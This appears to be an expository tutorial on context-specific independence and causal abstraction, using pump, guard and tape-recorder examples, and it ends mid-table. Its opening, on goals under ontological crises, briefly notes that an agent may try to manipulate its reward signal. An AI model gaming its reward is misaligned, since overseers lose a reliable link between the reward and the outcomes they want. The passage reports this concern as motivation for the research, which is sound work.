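# Context-specific independence and causal abstractions that hold only in some contexts

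## The question and the concepts it needs

Context-specific independence means that two variables in a probabilistic model are independent when a third has one value, but may be dependent when it has another. Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed causal model of a system and a coarser one, which holds when the two models agree about the effects of interventions. Research on the two subjects has mostly been separate. Both are relevant to whether a human concept can correspond to one internal variable of an AI in some contexts, a different variable in others, and no variable in the rest.

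Suppose a person looks after a water pump and has a simple model of it. The variable P is 1 when the pump is on and 0 when it is off. If the pump is on, water flows (F = 1) and a lamp lights up (L = 1). If the pump is off, neither happens. The whole model is two equations, F = P and L = P.

An AI system monitors the same installation with a more detailed model that has no variable P. The model has two motors, A and B, each 0 (off) or 1 (running), and a mode C, which is 0, 1 or 2. The flow follows motor A in modes 0 and 2 and motor B in mode 1. The lamp follows motor A in mode 0 and motor B in modes 1 and 2. All 12 combinations of A, B and C fit in a small table.

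| | A = 0, B = 0 | A = 0, B = 1 | A = 1, B = 0 | A = 1, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 0 | F = 0, L = 0 | F = 0, L = 0 | F = 1, L = 1 | F = 1, L = 1 |
| C = 1 | F = 0, L = 0 | F = 1, L = 1 | F = 0, L = 0 | F = 1, L = 1 |
| C = 2 | F = 0, L = 0 | F = 0, L = 1 | F = 1, L = 0 | F = 1, L = 1 |

A *context* is an assignment of values to some of the variables, such as C = 0. In the context C = 2, water can flow while the lamp stays dark. We want to know what "the pump is on" refers to in the AI's model in this context, and in the contexts C = 0 and C = 1. Most people can guess at least some of the answers, but a guess is hard to check without a precise account of when a concept in one model refers to something in another.

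### Where the question comes from

The question comes from a problem about goals. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) considered an agent whose goal is defined in terms of one model of the world, which the agent later replaces with a better one. Suppose the agent starts with classical physics and has the goal of keeping some region at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal is about atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly bounded objects, and the new model may not include them at all. The agent then cannot evaluate its options until someone, or some procedure, translates the goal. One solution is to define the goal in terms of the agent's own sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever the model. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the builders of an agent care about changes in the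 environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal.

De Blanc's own proposal was a map φ from the new model's states to the old model's. If U assigns a utility to each old state, then U∘φ (first translate, then apply U) assigns one to each new state. To find φ, he used a hill-climbing program to search for translations in both directions that made each model predict the other's transitions and sensory outputs as closely as possible. In his test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then learns that there are five places. The program matched the ends with the ends and split the middle place almost evenly between the two old middle places (0.503 and 0.496), so the right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and every other place had 0. He described the method as ad hoc. It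 covers only models with finitely many states and becomes intractable for large ones. Two other features matter more for the pump. A single φ covers the whole state space, and it gives every new state a probability distribution over old states, so no state can go without a translation. Someone who wants to give an AI an instruction about the pump, or ask it whether the pump is on, also needs a map between concepts, but it isn't obvious that this map should have either feature.

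### Graphs and probabilities

A *directed acyclic graph* is a set of points with arrows between them, in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. In a Bayesian network, each point is a variable, and the *parents* of a variable are the variables with an arrow into it. In the AI's model of the pump, A, B and C have no parents, and F and L each have all three as parents, so the graph has six arrows.

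A *conditional probability table* lists, for each combination of values of a variable's parents, the probability of each value of the variable itself. The table for F covers 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. Its entries are all 0 or 1, because the motors and the mode settle the flow completely; if a running motor moved water only 95% of the time, some entries would be 0.95 and 0.05. Together with the probabilities of the parentless variables, the tables fix the probability of every complete state by multiplication:

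$$P(c,a,b,f,l) = P(c)\,P(a)\,P(b)\,P(f \mid a,b,c)\,P(l \mid a,b,c)$$

Two variables X and Y are *conditionally independent* given Z when someone who already knows Z would learn nothing more about X from learning Y. In symbols, P(x | y, z) = P(x | z) for all values x, y and z for which y and z can occur together. If the equation fails for even one value of Z, X and Y are not conditionally independent given Z.

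Some conditional independences follow from the arrows alone, whatever numbers stand in the tables, and *d-separation* is the rule for reading them off. To see how it works, add to the pump's graph a switch S that controls motor A:

S → A, A → F, B → F, C → F, A → L, B → L, C → L

A path between two variables can follow arrows in either direction. In the chain S → A → F, knowing A blocks the path, because once we know whether motor A is running, the switch gives no further information about the flow. Knowing A also blocks a fork such as F ← A → L, but flow and lamp have two other common causes, B and C, so separating F from L requires knowing all three. In the path A → F ← B, two arrows meet at F, which makes F a collider, and the path is blocked unless F or something it influences is known. For example, the two motors are independent before F is observed, but if water is flowing and motor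 A is off, the table shows that the mode must be 1 and motor B must be running. A set of variables d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them, and X and Y are then conditionally independent given that set.

D-separation uses only the arrows, so it cannot capture independence that holds only in some contexts. No set of variables d-separates B and F, because an arrow runs from B to F. Yet in mode 0, motor B has no effect on the flow.

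### Causal models and interventions

A Bayesian network describes probabilities, which may or may not reflect causes. A *structural causal model* adds a claim about mechanisms. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines the deterministic version as a set of variables, a range of values for each, and for each variable a function that computes its value from the values of the others. The functions determine the arrows. Y is a parent of X if changing Y changes X for at least one setting of all the other variables. By this definition B is a parent of F even though it affects F only in mode 1, and the arrow looks the same as one that operates in every mode.

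An *intervention* on a variable replaces its function with a constant and leaves all the other functions unchanged. Intervening on a variable therefore differs from observing it. A person who sees water flowing can infer from F = P and L = P that the lamp is on. Pouring water through the pipe by hand amounts to replacing F = P with F = 1, which doesn't affect the lamp.

A model may also come with a list of the interventions it is meant to cover. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window. The experimenter can remove either bulb or both, but has no access to the light switch and no curtains to draw. The model therefore includes only the interventions that set one or both bulbs to "off". The choice of list matters a good deal when comparing two models.

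### When one causal model abstracts another

Let M be the low-level model (for the pump, the AI's) and M* the high-level model (the person's). Rubenstein and colleagues introduced the condition of *exact transformation* between two such models, and Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, write it for deterministic models as

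$$\tau\big(M_i(b)\big) = M^*_{\omega(i)}\big(\delta(b)\big)$$

for every input b and every intervention i under consideration. The symbols work as follows:

- b is an input to the low-level model, and i is an intervention on that model.
- M_i(b) is the complete state, with a value for every variable, that the low-level model reaches from input b with the intervention i in force.
- τ (tau) translates complete low-level states into complete high-level states.
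- δ (delta) translates inputs, and ω (omega) translates interventions.
- The right-hand side is therefore the state that the high-level model reaches from the translated input with the translated intervention in force.

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) describes the condition as reaching the same result in two ways, either by intervening at the low level and translating the outcome, or by translating the intervention and working out its outcome at the high level. (The paper uses "context" for a setting of the variables that a model leaves unexplained, which is narrower than the sense used here.) Its example is a vote with 99 voters, in three groups of 33, and two advertisements that a campaign may or may not run. The coarse model keeps only each group's total vote and the winner. It predicts the effects of the advertisements correctly, since members of a group react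 to them in the same way. But an intervention that forces voter number 3 to vote yes has no obvious counterpart at the level of group totals, because the group's total also depends on the other 32 people. The coarse model is an exact transformation only if such interventions are excluded from the set of allowed interventions.

The condition fails for total cholesterol. Rubenstein and colleagues recall that researchers once treated it as a cause of heart disease, and that diet experiments gave contradictory results. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart. If one diet raises LDL and another raises HDL by the same amount, the two diets are the same intervention at the high level, so the right-hand side of the equation is the same for both. The left-hand sides differ because one diet makes heart disease more likely and the other less likely,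 so no choice of high-level mechanism can satisfy the equation for both diets.

Sums and averages can still be good variables. Suppose n causes X₁, …, Xₙ act linearly on m effects Y₁, …, Yₘ, and each cause has the same total effect a, added up over all the Ys. Then the average of the effects is a·n/m times the average of the causes, plus noise, no matter which individual causes went up. Total cholesterol is a bad variable because its two parts have different effects.

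Beckers and Halpern consider exact transformation much too permissive. If the only intervention allowed in two unrelated models is to do nothing, and each model puts all its probability on a single state, then with a suitable τ each counts as an exact transformation of the other. They also object that ω can be chosen independently of τ. With a convenient ω, a model in which X₁ causes X₂ and a model in which the two are unconnected count as transformations of each other, provided that every intervention allowed on the unconnected pair sets both variables to the same value. Their stricter definitions don't rely on particular probabilities, require τ to reach every high-level state, and derive ω from τ.

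*Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) replies that the objection about probabilities does not apply to its own framework, where the consistency condition holds independently of the probabilities. That seems right, but it defends a successor to the 2017 definition and does not answer the case against the original. The point about probabilities matters less for deterministic models like the pump's. The point about ω matters a lot, because with enough freedom in translating interventions, almost any concept can be made to "refer" to almost anything.

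*Constructive abstraction*, the most restrictive notion in Beckers and Halpern's series, removes most of that freedom. It divides the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups. Each high-level variable has one group, its *cell*, and a function that computes its value only from the variables in that cell. One further group, possibly empty, holds the low-level variables that the high-level model leaves out. The translation τ applies each function to its own cell.

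Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, work through an example with a neural network of thirteen variables. The high-level model is a logic circuit with three gates. The first gate outputs 1 if the first two inputs agree, the second does the same for the other two inputs, and the third outputs 1 if the first two gates agree. In the network, the cell of the first gate is a pair of neurons. One computes x₁ − x₂ and the other x₂ − x₁, each with negative results set to zero. Both neurons are therefore zero if the two inputs are equal, and exactly one is positive if they differ. So the function for this cell returns 1 if the two neurons have equal values. Four neurons further along have no counterpart in the circuit and go into the leftover group.

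For the pump, F and L appear in both models and can each be their own cell, which leaves A, B and C as candidates for the cell of P. The definition assigns P one cell and one function, which must work in all three modes. Beckers and Halpern require the function to have a value for every setting of the cell, but Geiger and colleagues do not.

### Testing an abstraction on a neural network

In the pump example, the low-level model is known and small. In a real neural network, the low-level variables are thousands or millions of activations, and nobody knows in advance which ones make up the cell of a given concept. Researchers therefore guess a cell and test the guess with *interchange interventions*, in which they run the network on one input but set the suspected cell to the value it has when the network runs on a different input.

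*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network computes the sum of the first two at some internal location and then adds the third. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. Researchers then run it again on (1, 2, 3), but overwrite that location with the value it holds when the input is (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is correct, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The hypothesis about this location passes if predictions like this hold for every pair of inputs.

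Checking that the network gives the right answers is easier but not enough. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations (2023)* gives an example of a network with perfect behaviour in which an interchange intervention produces a different output from the one the high-level model predicts, so the proposed cells are wrong. Training a probe, a small classifier that tries to read a quantity off the activations, is also easier but not enough, because a probe can succeed on activations that have no influence on the output. When Geiger and colleagues compared the methods on a language model, probes detected the quantity at nearly every location they tried, while interchange interventions identified only a few.

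*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such swaps for which the network and the high-level model give the same output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes a score of 100% to mean that the high-level model abstracts the network exactly, and a lower score to measure how good the approximation is. Even a perfect score covers only the swaps tested. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that interchange interventions only put a cell into states it reaches on some actual input. Exact transformation in general can also cover interventions that push the network into states no input produces.

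Imperfect scores are harder to interpret. An accuracy of 67% could come from a hypothesis that is exactly right in two of three modes and useless in the third, or from one that fails on a third of the swaps in every mode. The average doesn't distinguish these cases, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to rely on the concept.

The 2021 experiments partly separated the two. The task was to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, and the main network, built on the language model BERT, got about 88% of the test cases right. The researchers took 1,000 examples that the network classified correctly and ran the swaps for all million ordered pairs. They linked two examples if the swaps in both directions gave the predicted output, then looked for the largest group in which every example was linked to every other. The high-level model is an abstraction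 of the network on such a group, and they restricted their conclusions to it. They report groups of significant size for almost all of the intermediate variables they tested, and much smaller ones for a weaker network that got about 46% of the cases right. But they found each group by looking at which swaps had worked. The method doesn't provide a variable, like the pump's mode C, whose value would show in advance whether a new example belongs to the group.

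## Context-specific independence: definition and tests

The pump's graph has an arrow from motor B to the flow F, although motor B affects F only in mode 1. To express this restriction exactly, we need a definition of independence that applies to one context at a time.

### The definition

Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (1996), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, gave the definition that later work uses. Let X, Y and Z be sets of variables, and let c be a context, an assignment of values to some further variables. X and Y are independent given Z in context c if

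$$P(X \mid Z, c, Y) = P(X \mid Z, c) \quad \text{whenever } P(Y, Z, c) > 0$$

Capital letters range over all values of the variables, while lowercase c is one fixed assignment. The condition on the right excludes combinations of values with probability zero, for which the conditional probability is undefined. Z may be empty.

For the pump, let X be the flow F, Y motor B and Z motor A, and let c be C = 0. Suppose again that a running motor moves water only 95% of the time. In mode 0, the probability of flow is 0.95 if motor A is running and 0 if it is off, whether or not motor B is running, so the equation holds. In mode 1 with motor A running, the probability is 0.95 if motor B is running and 0 if it isn't, so the equation fails. Ordinary conditional independence of F and B given A and C requires the equation to hold in all three modes. Conversely, independence in every context that a set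 of variables can form is ordinary conditional independence given those variables, as *First-Order Context-Specific Likelihood Weighting in Hybrid Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2022) points out.

Natural cases are easy to find. *Identifying Causal Effects via Context-specific Independence Relations* (Tikka, Hyttinen and Karvanen, 2020) mentions an antibiotic whose dose normally affects the number of bacteria, but has no effect on bacteria with a certain mutation. *Exploiting Contextual Independence In Probabilistic Inference* (Poole and Zhang, 2003) gives the example of a house whose indoor temperature depends on the weather when the air conditioning is off and on the thermostat when it is on. It also describes a bank that asks loan applicants about the value of their house only if they own one, so for applicants who rent, the decision is independent of the answer to that question.

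Context-specific independence shows up as repetition in a conditional probability table. Boutilier and colleagues consider a variable X with three parents U, V and W, each true or false. The full table has eight distributions over X, one for each combination. Now suppose that V and W stop mattering once U is true. The four rows in which U is true then contain the same distribution, so the table needs at most five different ones. The tree that Boutilier and colleagues draw for this table has only four, because W also stops mattering when U is false and V is true:

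- p₁ if U is true
- p₂ if U is false and V is true
- p₃ if U and V are false and W is true
- p₄ if all three are false

### CSI-separation

A single table is enough to check whether a variable depends on one of its parents in a given context. It isn't enough for a question such as whether the switch S, which controls motor A, tells us anything about the lamp in mode 2. For questions like this, Boutilier and colleagues devised a test called *CSI-separation*, which has three steps:

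1. For each arrow Y → X, look at the rows of X's table that agree with the context c. If changing Y never changes the distribution of X in these rows, whatever values the other parents have, the arrow is *vacuous* in c.
2. Delete all the vacuous arrows. The result is the context-specific graph, which Boutilier and colleagues write as B(c). (This B stands for the Bayesian network and has nothing to do with motor B.)
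3. Run d-separation on the graph that remains, and treat the variables in the context as known, along with those in Z.

The third step is necessary because a vacuous arrow doesn't guarantee that the variables it connects are independent. If motor A started whenever motor B did, we could still learn something about the flow in mode 0 from motor B, by way of motor A.

In the pump's graph, the first two steps give a different result for each mode.

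| Context | Vacuous arrows | Arrows left between motors and outputs |
|---|---|---|
| C = 0 | B → F, B → L | A → F, A → L |
| C = 1 | A → F, A → L | B → F, B → L |
| C = 2 | B → F, A → L | A → F, B → L |

The context fixes the value of C, so the arrows from C to F and L stay in the graph but can't connect flow and lamp. In mode 2, no other path connects them, so flow and lamp are independent. The switch still affects the flow in this mode but is independent of the lamp. In mode 0, the path F ← A → L remains, and knowing motor A blocks it. In the full graph, separating flow and lamp requires knowing B and C as well.

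A context can also include effects. Suppose we know that the mode is 0 and that water is flowing. In the full graph, F is a collider between the two motors, so they are not d-separated once we know F and may be dependent. But B → F is vacuous in mode 0, and deleting it removes the collider. The test then correctly shows that the motors are independent in this context, because we can infer from the flow that motor A is running but learn nothing about motor B.

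Boutilier and colleagues state two theorems about the test. Both assume a graph and a list of local independences, which specify which arrows are vacuous in which contexts. According to Theorem 2.4, the test is *sound*, meaning that every independence it finds holds in every distribution that fits the graph and the list. According to Theorem 2.5, the test is also *complete*, meaning that at least one such distribution has no independences apart from those the test finds. If Theorem 2.5 is right, any independence the test misses must depend on the particular numbers in the tables, as when two influences happen to cancel out.

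Theorem 2.4 makes the test safe to use. Theorem 2.5 is too strong as stated, because the test misses some independences that follow from the graph and the list alone.

### Reasoning by cases

Consider a simple tape recorder with two modes. In record mode, noise in the room changes the signal on the tape, and the loudspeaker is silent. In play mode, an old recording on the tape drives the loudspeaker, and noise in the room doesn't affect the tape. Let N be the noise, T the signal on the piece of tape now in the machine, O the loudspeaker's output and R the mode. The graph has four arrows:

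N → T, T → O, R → T, R → O

In play mode N → T is vacuous, and in record mode T → O is vacuous, so the test finds that N and O are independent in each mode. These are the only two modes, so N and O are independent given R, which is an ordinary conditional independence. But if we test for this directly, conditioning on R without fixing a context, the test deletes neither arrow, because neither is vacuous in both modes. The path N → T → O stays open, and the test misses the independence because it checks each arrow separately and so doesn't detect that one of the two is vacuous in every mode.

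*Labeled Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Pensar, Nyman and colleagues, 2013) derives the same pattern of independences for an abstract graph with four variables. The paper concludes that CSI-separation is sound but not complete, and credits Koller and Friedman (2009) with noticing that some independences require reasoning by cases. This conclusion contradicts Theorem 2.5 as stated. According to the theorem, there is a distribution that fits the tape recorder and in which noise and output are dependent given the mode, but no such distribution exists. Excluding the empty context doesn't fix the theorem, because we could add an unrelated variable to the graph, use one of its values as the context, and get the same failure.

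The completeness claim holds when the context already determines which arrows are vacuous, as each of the pump's modes does. Removing those arrows leaves an ordinary network, with no further cases to consider. In ordinary networks, d-separation finds every conditional independence that the graph implies, a known result restated in *A logical approach to context-specific independence* (2019).

Checking each mode separately shows that noise and output are independent *given* the mode. To conclude that they are also independent when the mode is unknown, we need another premise. It is enough that the noise is independent of the mode, as it is in the graph above. If people tend to press "record" when the room is noisy, the conclusion fails, because a silent loudspeaker is then a sign of record mode and so of a noisy room, even though the noise doesn't influence the loudspeaker in either mode.

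Checking every case can take a long time because the number of contexts grows exponentially with the number of variables. *A logical approach to context-specific independence* shows that finding all the independences implied by a labelled graph, where each arrow's label lists the contexts in which that arrow is vacuous, is coNP-hard, so probably no method is fast on every such graph. Checking d-separation, by comparison, takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

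Tikka and colleagues report that CSI-separation misses many important independences in practice, so they built a search that runs the quickest checks first. It looks for the independence among the labels, then runs CSI-separation, then looks for a set of variables to split into cases. Before it combines the cases, it checks for a premise like the one about noise and mode. It also groups contexts that leave the same graph into one case. A pump with fifty modes but only three patterns of vacuous arrows would need only three checks.

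### Reading independence off a tree

The first step of CSI-separation requires finding the vacuous arrows, which is slow if the tables are large. Boutilier and colleagues therefore store each table as a tree. Each branching point tests the value of one parent, and each leaf contains a distribution. For the pump's flow, a good tree tests the mode first, then tests motor A if the mode is 0 or 2, or motor B if the mode is 1. This tree has six leaves, whereas the full table has 12 rows.

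The arrow Y → X is vacuous in a context if no path from the root that agrees with the context tests Y (Theorem 3.2). In mode 0, for example, the paths that agree with the context test only C and A, so B → F is vacuous. If some such path does test Y, the leaves can be filled in so that Y matters (Theorem 3.3). No method that uses only the shape of the tree can therefore reliably identify more vacuous arrows. One pass through the tree is enough to find all the vacuous arrows into X.

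The tree may still hide an independence if it tests the variables in an unlucky order. Suppose the tree for the flow tests motor A first, then the mode, and then motor B if the mode is 1. This tree has eight leaves and gives the same probabilities, but every path now starts with a test of motor A, even in mode 1, where motor A makes no difference. The paths therefore don't show that A → F is vacuous in mode 1. To see that, we'd have to notice that the branches for mode 1 are identical on both sides of the tree.

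Changing the order solves the problem for the pump, but Poole and Zhang give a small example where no order does. A variable has two parents, and its probability is p₁ if both are true and p₂ otherwise. An alarm that can sound only if it is armed and the door is open works this way. If the alarm isn't armed, the door doesn't matter, and if the door is closed, it doesn't matter whether the alarm is armed. A tree has to test one of the two variables first, and that variable then appears on every path, so the tree can show only one of the two independences. Pensar and colleagues use a similar example to argue for labels on arrows, which can record both. They also consider decision graphs, in which several branches can lead to the same leaf. Decision graphs are more flexible than trees, but independences are harder to read off them.

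Boutilier and colleagues also note that even the smallest tree for a table may be exponentially larger than a description that allows arbitrary combinations of "and", "or" and "not". They accept these limits because inference needs only soundness. A program that overlooks an independence does unnecessary work, but its answers are still correct.

### Faster inference

Inference here means computing the probability of some variables from observations of others. The simplest way context-specific independence helps is by making the probability tables smaller. Boutilier and colleagues describe a binary variable with five binary parents, where the first parent determines whether the variable depends on the second and third or on the fourth and fifth. Two tables with four entries each, plus a fixed eight-row table that selects between them, can replace the full 32-entry table.

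The savings can grow during the calculation. *Variable elimination*, a standard method, removes the variables that aren't in the query one at a time. To remove a variable, it multiplies all the tables that include it and sums over its values, and the product can be much larger than any of the originals. Poole and Zhang's version attaches a context to each table and multiplies two tables only where their contexts are compatible and both tables depend on the variable being removed.

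Poole and Zhang illustrate this with two houses, Fred's and Mary's, in the same weather. Each house's temperature depends on the outdoor temperature if its air conditioning is broken, and on its thermostat otherwise. Removing the outdoor temperature by the standard method produces a 128-entry table over seven binary variables. But the weather links the houses only if both air conditioners are broken, so the program can otherwise handle them separately. Their method needs tables with 24 entries in total, compared with 72 for a version that uses contexts but multiplies whenever the standard method does.

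They also compared running times for 60 random queries on a 32-variable network from a public repository. Their method was often much faster, and one query took 1.7 seconds instead of 57. In a few cases it was much slower, and one query took 14 seconds instead of 2.6, because keeping track of contexts takes time even when it saves no multiplications.

The experiment shows that large savings are possible, but not how often they occur in real models. Poole and Zhang created the context-specific independences in this network by treating probabilities within 0.05 of each other as equal. When they lowered the threshold to 0.03, they found none.

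## Multinets and labelled graphs

In the networks described so far, context-specific independence appears only in the probability tables or trees, not in the graph. *Bayesian multinets* show it graphically by using a separate graph for each context, while *labelled graphs* use a single graph and mark on each arrow the contexts in which it is vacuous.

### The guard's problem

*Knowledge representation and inference in similarity networks and Bayesian multinets* (Geiger and Heckerman, 1996) uses the example of a guard at the entrance to a secured building. (This is Dan Geiger, not the Geiger who works on causal abstraction.) The guard must decide whether each person who approaches is a worker, a visitor or a spy, and can see the person's gender and whether they wear a badge. Most spies are men. Spies always wear a badge to fool the guard, and visitors don't have one. Among the workers, women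 wear their badges more often than men do.

Let h be the type of person, g the gender and b the badge. An ordinary Bayesian network for this story has three arrows:

h → g, h → b, g → b

The arrow from gender to badge is there only because of the workers. If we know that someone is a spy, we learn nothing about the badge from their gender, since all spies wear one. The same goes for visitors. With this fact, the model needs fewer probabilities.

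| | Ordinary network | Using the independence |
|---|---|---|
| Type of person | 2 | 2 |
| Gender, given type | 3 | 3 |
| Badge, given type and gender | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 9 |

The three types need only two probabilities because the third follows from the other two. The ordinary network has one badge probability for each of the six combinations of type and gender, but only four are needed, one for spies, one for visitors and two for workers.

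Saving two numbers makes little difference. The savings can be much larger in bigger models, because the number of probabilities can grow exponentially with the number of variables, while the overhead of keeping several networks grows only linearly.

### One network for each group of hypotheses

A multinet is built around a *distinguished variable*, whose values determine which network applies. In the guard's case this is the type of person, and its values are the hypotheses that the guard has to choose between. Geiger and Heckerman divide the values into non-overlapping groups A₁, …, Aₖ that together include all of them. For each group Aᵢ they draw a Bayesian network of the distribution

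$$P(h, u_1, \dots, u_n \mid h \in A_i)$$

where u₁, …, uₙ are all the other variables. These k graphs are the *local networks*, and the set of them is the multinet.

The guard's multinet has two local networks. The network for spies and visitors has the arrows h → g and h → b, and no arrow between gender and badge. The network for workers has the arrow g → b, and h has only one possible value there. For the pump, the natural distinguished variable is the mode C, with a separate network for each of the three modes.

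A group is slightly more general than a context because it can contain several values, while a context fixes one. Groups therefore make it possible to draw *subset independence*, in which a variable is independent of h as long as h stays within a certain group. Suppose executives also use the entrance. They wear badges as workers do, but only executives arrive by limousine. With the groups {spy, visitor} and {worker, executive}, the limousine gets an arrow from h only in the network for workers and executives, because neither spies nor visitors ever arrive in one. Gender and badge are also independent of h within {worker, executive}.

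To identify someone, the guard needs the posterior, which is the probability of each type given what he has seen. For each type, the algorithm uses the local network to compute how probable the observations would be if the person were of that type. It then multiplies the result by the type's prior probability and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. Geiger and Heckerman (1993), in *Inference Algorithms for Similarity Networks*, write this out for a guard who sees a badge but doesn't notice the person's gender. With three types of people, the equations are

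$$P(\text{spy} \mid \text{badge}) = k \, P(\text{spy}) \, P(\text{badge} \mid \text{spy})$$

$$P(\text{visitor} \mid \text{badge}) = k \, P(\text{visitor}) \, P(\text{badge} \mid \text{visitor})$$

$$P(\text{worker} \mid \text{badge}) = k \, P(\text{worker}) \sum_g P(g \mid \text{worker}) \, P(\text{badge} \mid g, \text{worker})$$

where k is the rescaling factor. Only the equation for workers has a sum over gender. An algorithm that uses the ordinary graph has to compute this sum for all three types, since nothing in the graph indicates that it is unnecessary for spies and visitors.

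Suppose 90% of the people who approach are workers, 8% are visitors and 2% are spies. Half of the workers are women, and 80% of the women and 60% of the men wear their badges. The products are 0.02 for spies, 0 for visitors and 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 for workers, so the probability that a person with a badge is a spy is 0.02/0.65, or about 3%. If the guard also notices that the person is a man, and 90% of spies are men, the products become 0.018 for spies and 0.27 for workers, and the probability rises to about 6%. Gender is still evidence about who is a spy, even though it is independent of the badge among spies.

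This calculation needs the share of workers, which has to come from outside the local networks. The network for spies and visitors shows that visitors are four times as common as spies, but neither network shows how common either group is relative to workers. Together, the two networks hold the other eight of the nine probabilities.

Multinets work best if the distinguished variable has no parents. Geiger and Heckerman consider a guard who has received two independent reports about possible reasons for spying, one military and one economic. Both reports make a spy more likely, so both have arrows into the distinguished variable h, making h a collider. Once we know that someone is a spy, a military motive makes an economic one less likely. The local network for spies and visitors therefore needs an arrow between the reports that the full network doesn't have, and the probabilities for this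 arrow are hard to estimate.

Their solution is to first use the reports in a small separate network to update the prior probabilities of the types. The guard then uses these new priors with the old multinet. This works if the reports are related to gender and badges only through the type of person. If they aren't, Geiger and Heckerman suggest merging the local networks into one ordinary network and adding the reports to it, but then the context-specific independences are again visible only in the tables. The pump's mode has no parents, so the problem doesn't come up. In a neural network it probably would, because the network would have to compute from its input any variable that sets the mode.

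### Leaving out variables that don't help

Every local network in a multinet has to include every variable, which can demand a lot of the person who supplies the probabilities. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (Heckerman, 1991) describes the construction of Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases from tissue samples. It had to distinguish more than 60 diseases using about 100 features. The pathologist Bharat Nathwani provided the medical knowledge, including judgements about which features depend on which. When asked whether one feature would change his expectation of another, he sometimes replied that he had never thought about the two together. Those features were relevant to separate sets of diseases, which he never confused with each other.

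A multinet can lose information if each local network leaves out the variables that don't help to tell its hypotheses apart. Gender and badge don't help to tell workers from executives, so we'd drop both from the network for {worker, executive}. But no other network includes workers, so the model would no longer show that female workers wear badges more often than male workers.

A *similarity network* avoids this by using overlapping groups. For the guard these are {spy, visitor}, {visitor, worker} and {worker, executive}. Badge and gender can be left out of the network for workers and executives because they appear in the one for visitors and workers. The groups must form a *connected cover*, which means that every hypothesis is in some group and a chain of overlapping groups links any two hypotheses. Geiger and Heckerman also define precisely when a variable does not help. They draw the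 group's network without superfluous arrows and omit the variable if no path connects it to h. A variable with no direct arrow from h therefore stays in if a path through other variables connects it to h.

Diagnosis works by chaining ratios. Suppose that, given the observations, one local network makes a visitor twice as probable as a spy, another makes a worker five times as probable as a visitor, and a third makes an executive a tenth as probable as a worker. Then spies, visitors, workers and executives are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 10 : 1, so the probability of a spy is 1/14. Chaining the ratios that hold before any observation gives the prior probabilities, so a similarity network, unlike a multinet, doesn't need them to be specified separately.

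The method assumes that every combination of values has nonzero probability, but in the guard's story a person with a badge can't be a visitor. The ratios link spies to workers only through visitors, so when the guard sees a badge, they no longer determine whether a spy or a worker is more likely. For such cases, Geiger and Heckerman give a slower algorithm that first converts the similarity network into a multinet with one network per hypothesis. The network for executives, for example, takes its limousine probability from {worker, executive} and copies its gender and badge probabilities from the workers in {visitor, worker}, which is valid because workers and executives don't differ in these two respects. The algorithm then applies Bayes' rule as before.

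A similarity network may leave out some information altogether. Suppose the model also has a variable for whether the guard's car started this morning, which is independent of everything else. This variable doesn't help distinguish any hypotheses, so it appears in no local network, and we can't recover its probability. Geiger and Heckerman therefore show that similarity networks are not *inferentially complete*, meaning that we can't always reconstruct the full joint distribution from them. But similarity networks are *diagnostically complete*. As long as no hypothesis has a prior probability of zero, we can compute the posterior of every hypothesis from any set of observations. We can therefore use a model that leaves out information to answer every question of one kind, even if we can't use it to answer some questions of another kind.

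Omitting irrelevant features made a large difference for Pathfinder. An early version inaccurately assumed that all features were independent given the disease. Heckerman and Nathwani tried to draw a single network with the dependencies and failed. They then built a similarity network, spending about 3 hours on a graph that links diseases a pathologist might confuse and another 32 on the local networks for each linked pair. Most of the local networks were small, and the one for two forms of Hodgkin's disease has only four features. Geiger and Heckerman report in *Advances in Probabilistic Reasoning* that fewer than 20% of the findings in this field are relevant to any given pair of diseases.

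Small local networks can also make inference faster. With 100 binary variables, inference in a single network takes on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ steps in the worst case. With 100 local networks of 20 variables each, the worst case is on the order of 100 × 2²⁰ steps, or about 100 million.

The Pathfinder case is good evidence that experts can build models this way when a direct approach is too hard, but it comes from one project with one main expert, who could start from the earlier version's list of diseases and features. According to Geiger and Heckerman, a formal evaluation found that Pathfinder was at least as accurate as the expert. Similarity networks weren't solely responsible for this accuracy, or for the reduction from 74,854 probabilities to 13,736. Nathwani achieved that reduction with a separate tool, by grouping the diseases for which a feature has the same probabilities. Heckerman eventually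 merged the local networks into one ordinary network, so the final graph didn't show the context-specific independences.

### Labels on arrows

Pensar and colleagues keep the single graph and add the missing information to its arrows. In the guard's network, they label the arrow from gender to badge {spy, visitor}, which means that the arrow is vacuous if the person is a spy or a visitor. The labelled graph needs nine probabilities, like the multinet.

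In general, let Y → X be an arrow and let Z be all the *other* parents of X. The label on the arrow is the set of assignments to Z under which X is independent of Y:

$$\mathcal{L}_{Y \to X} = \{\, z : X \perp Y \mid Z = z \,\}$$

Each entry in the label on an arrow into X gives a value to every other parent of X. If X has only one parent, its arrow can't have a label, because there are no other parents whose values could make the arrow vacuous.

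If we assume that both motors are equally reliable in every mode, the arrows into the pump's flow F have the following labels.

| Arrow | Assignments in the label |
|---|---|
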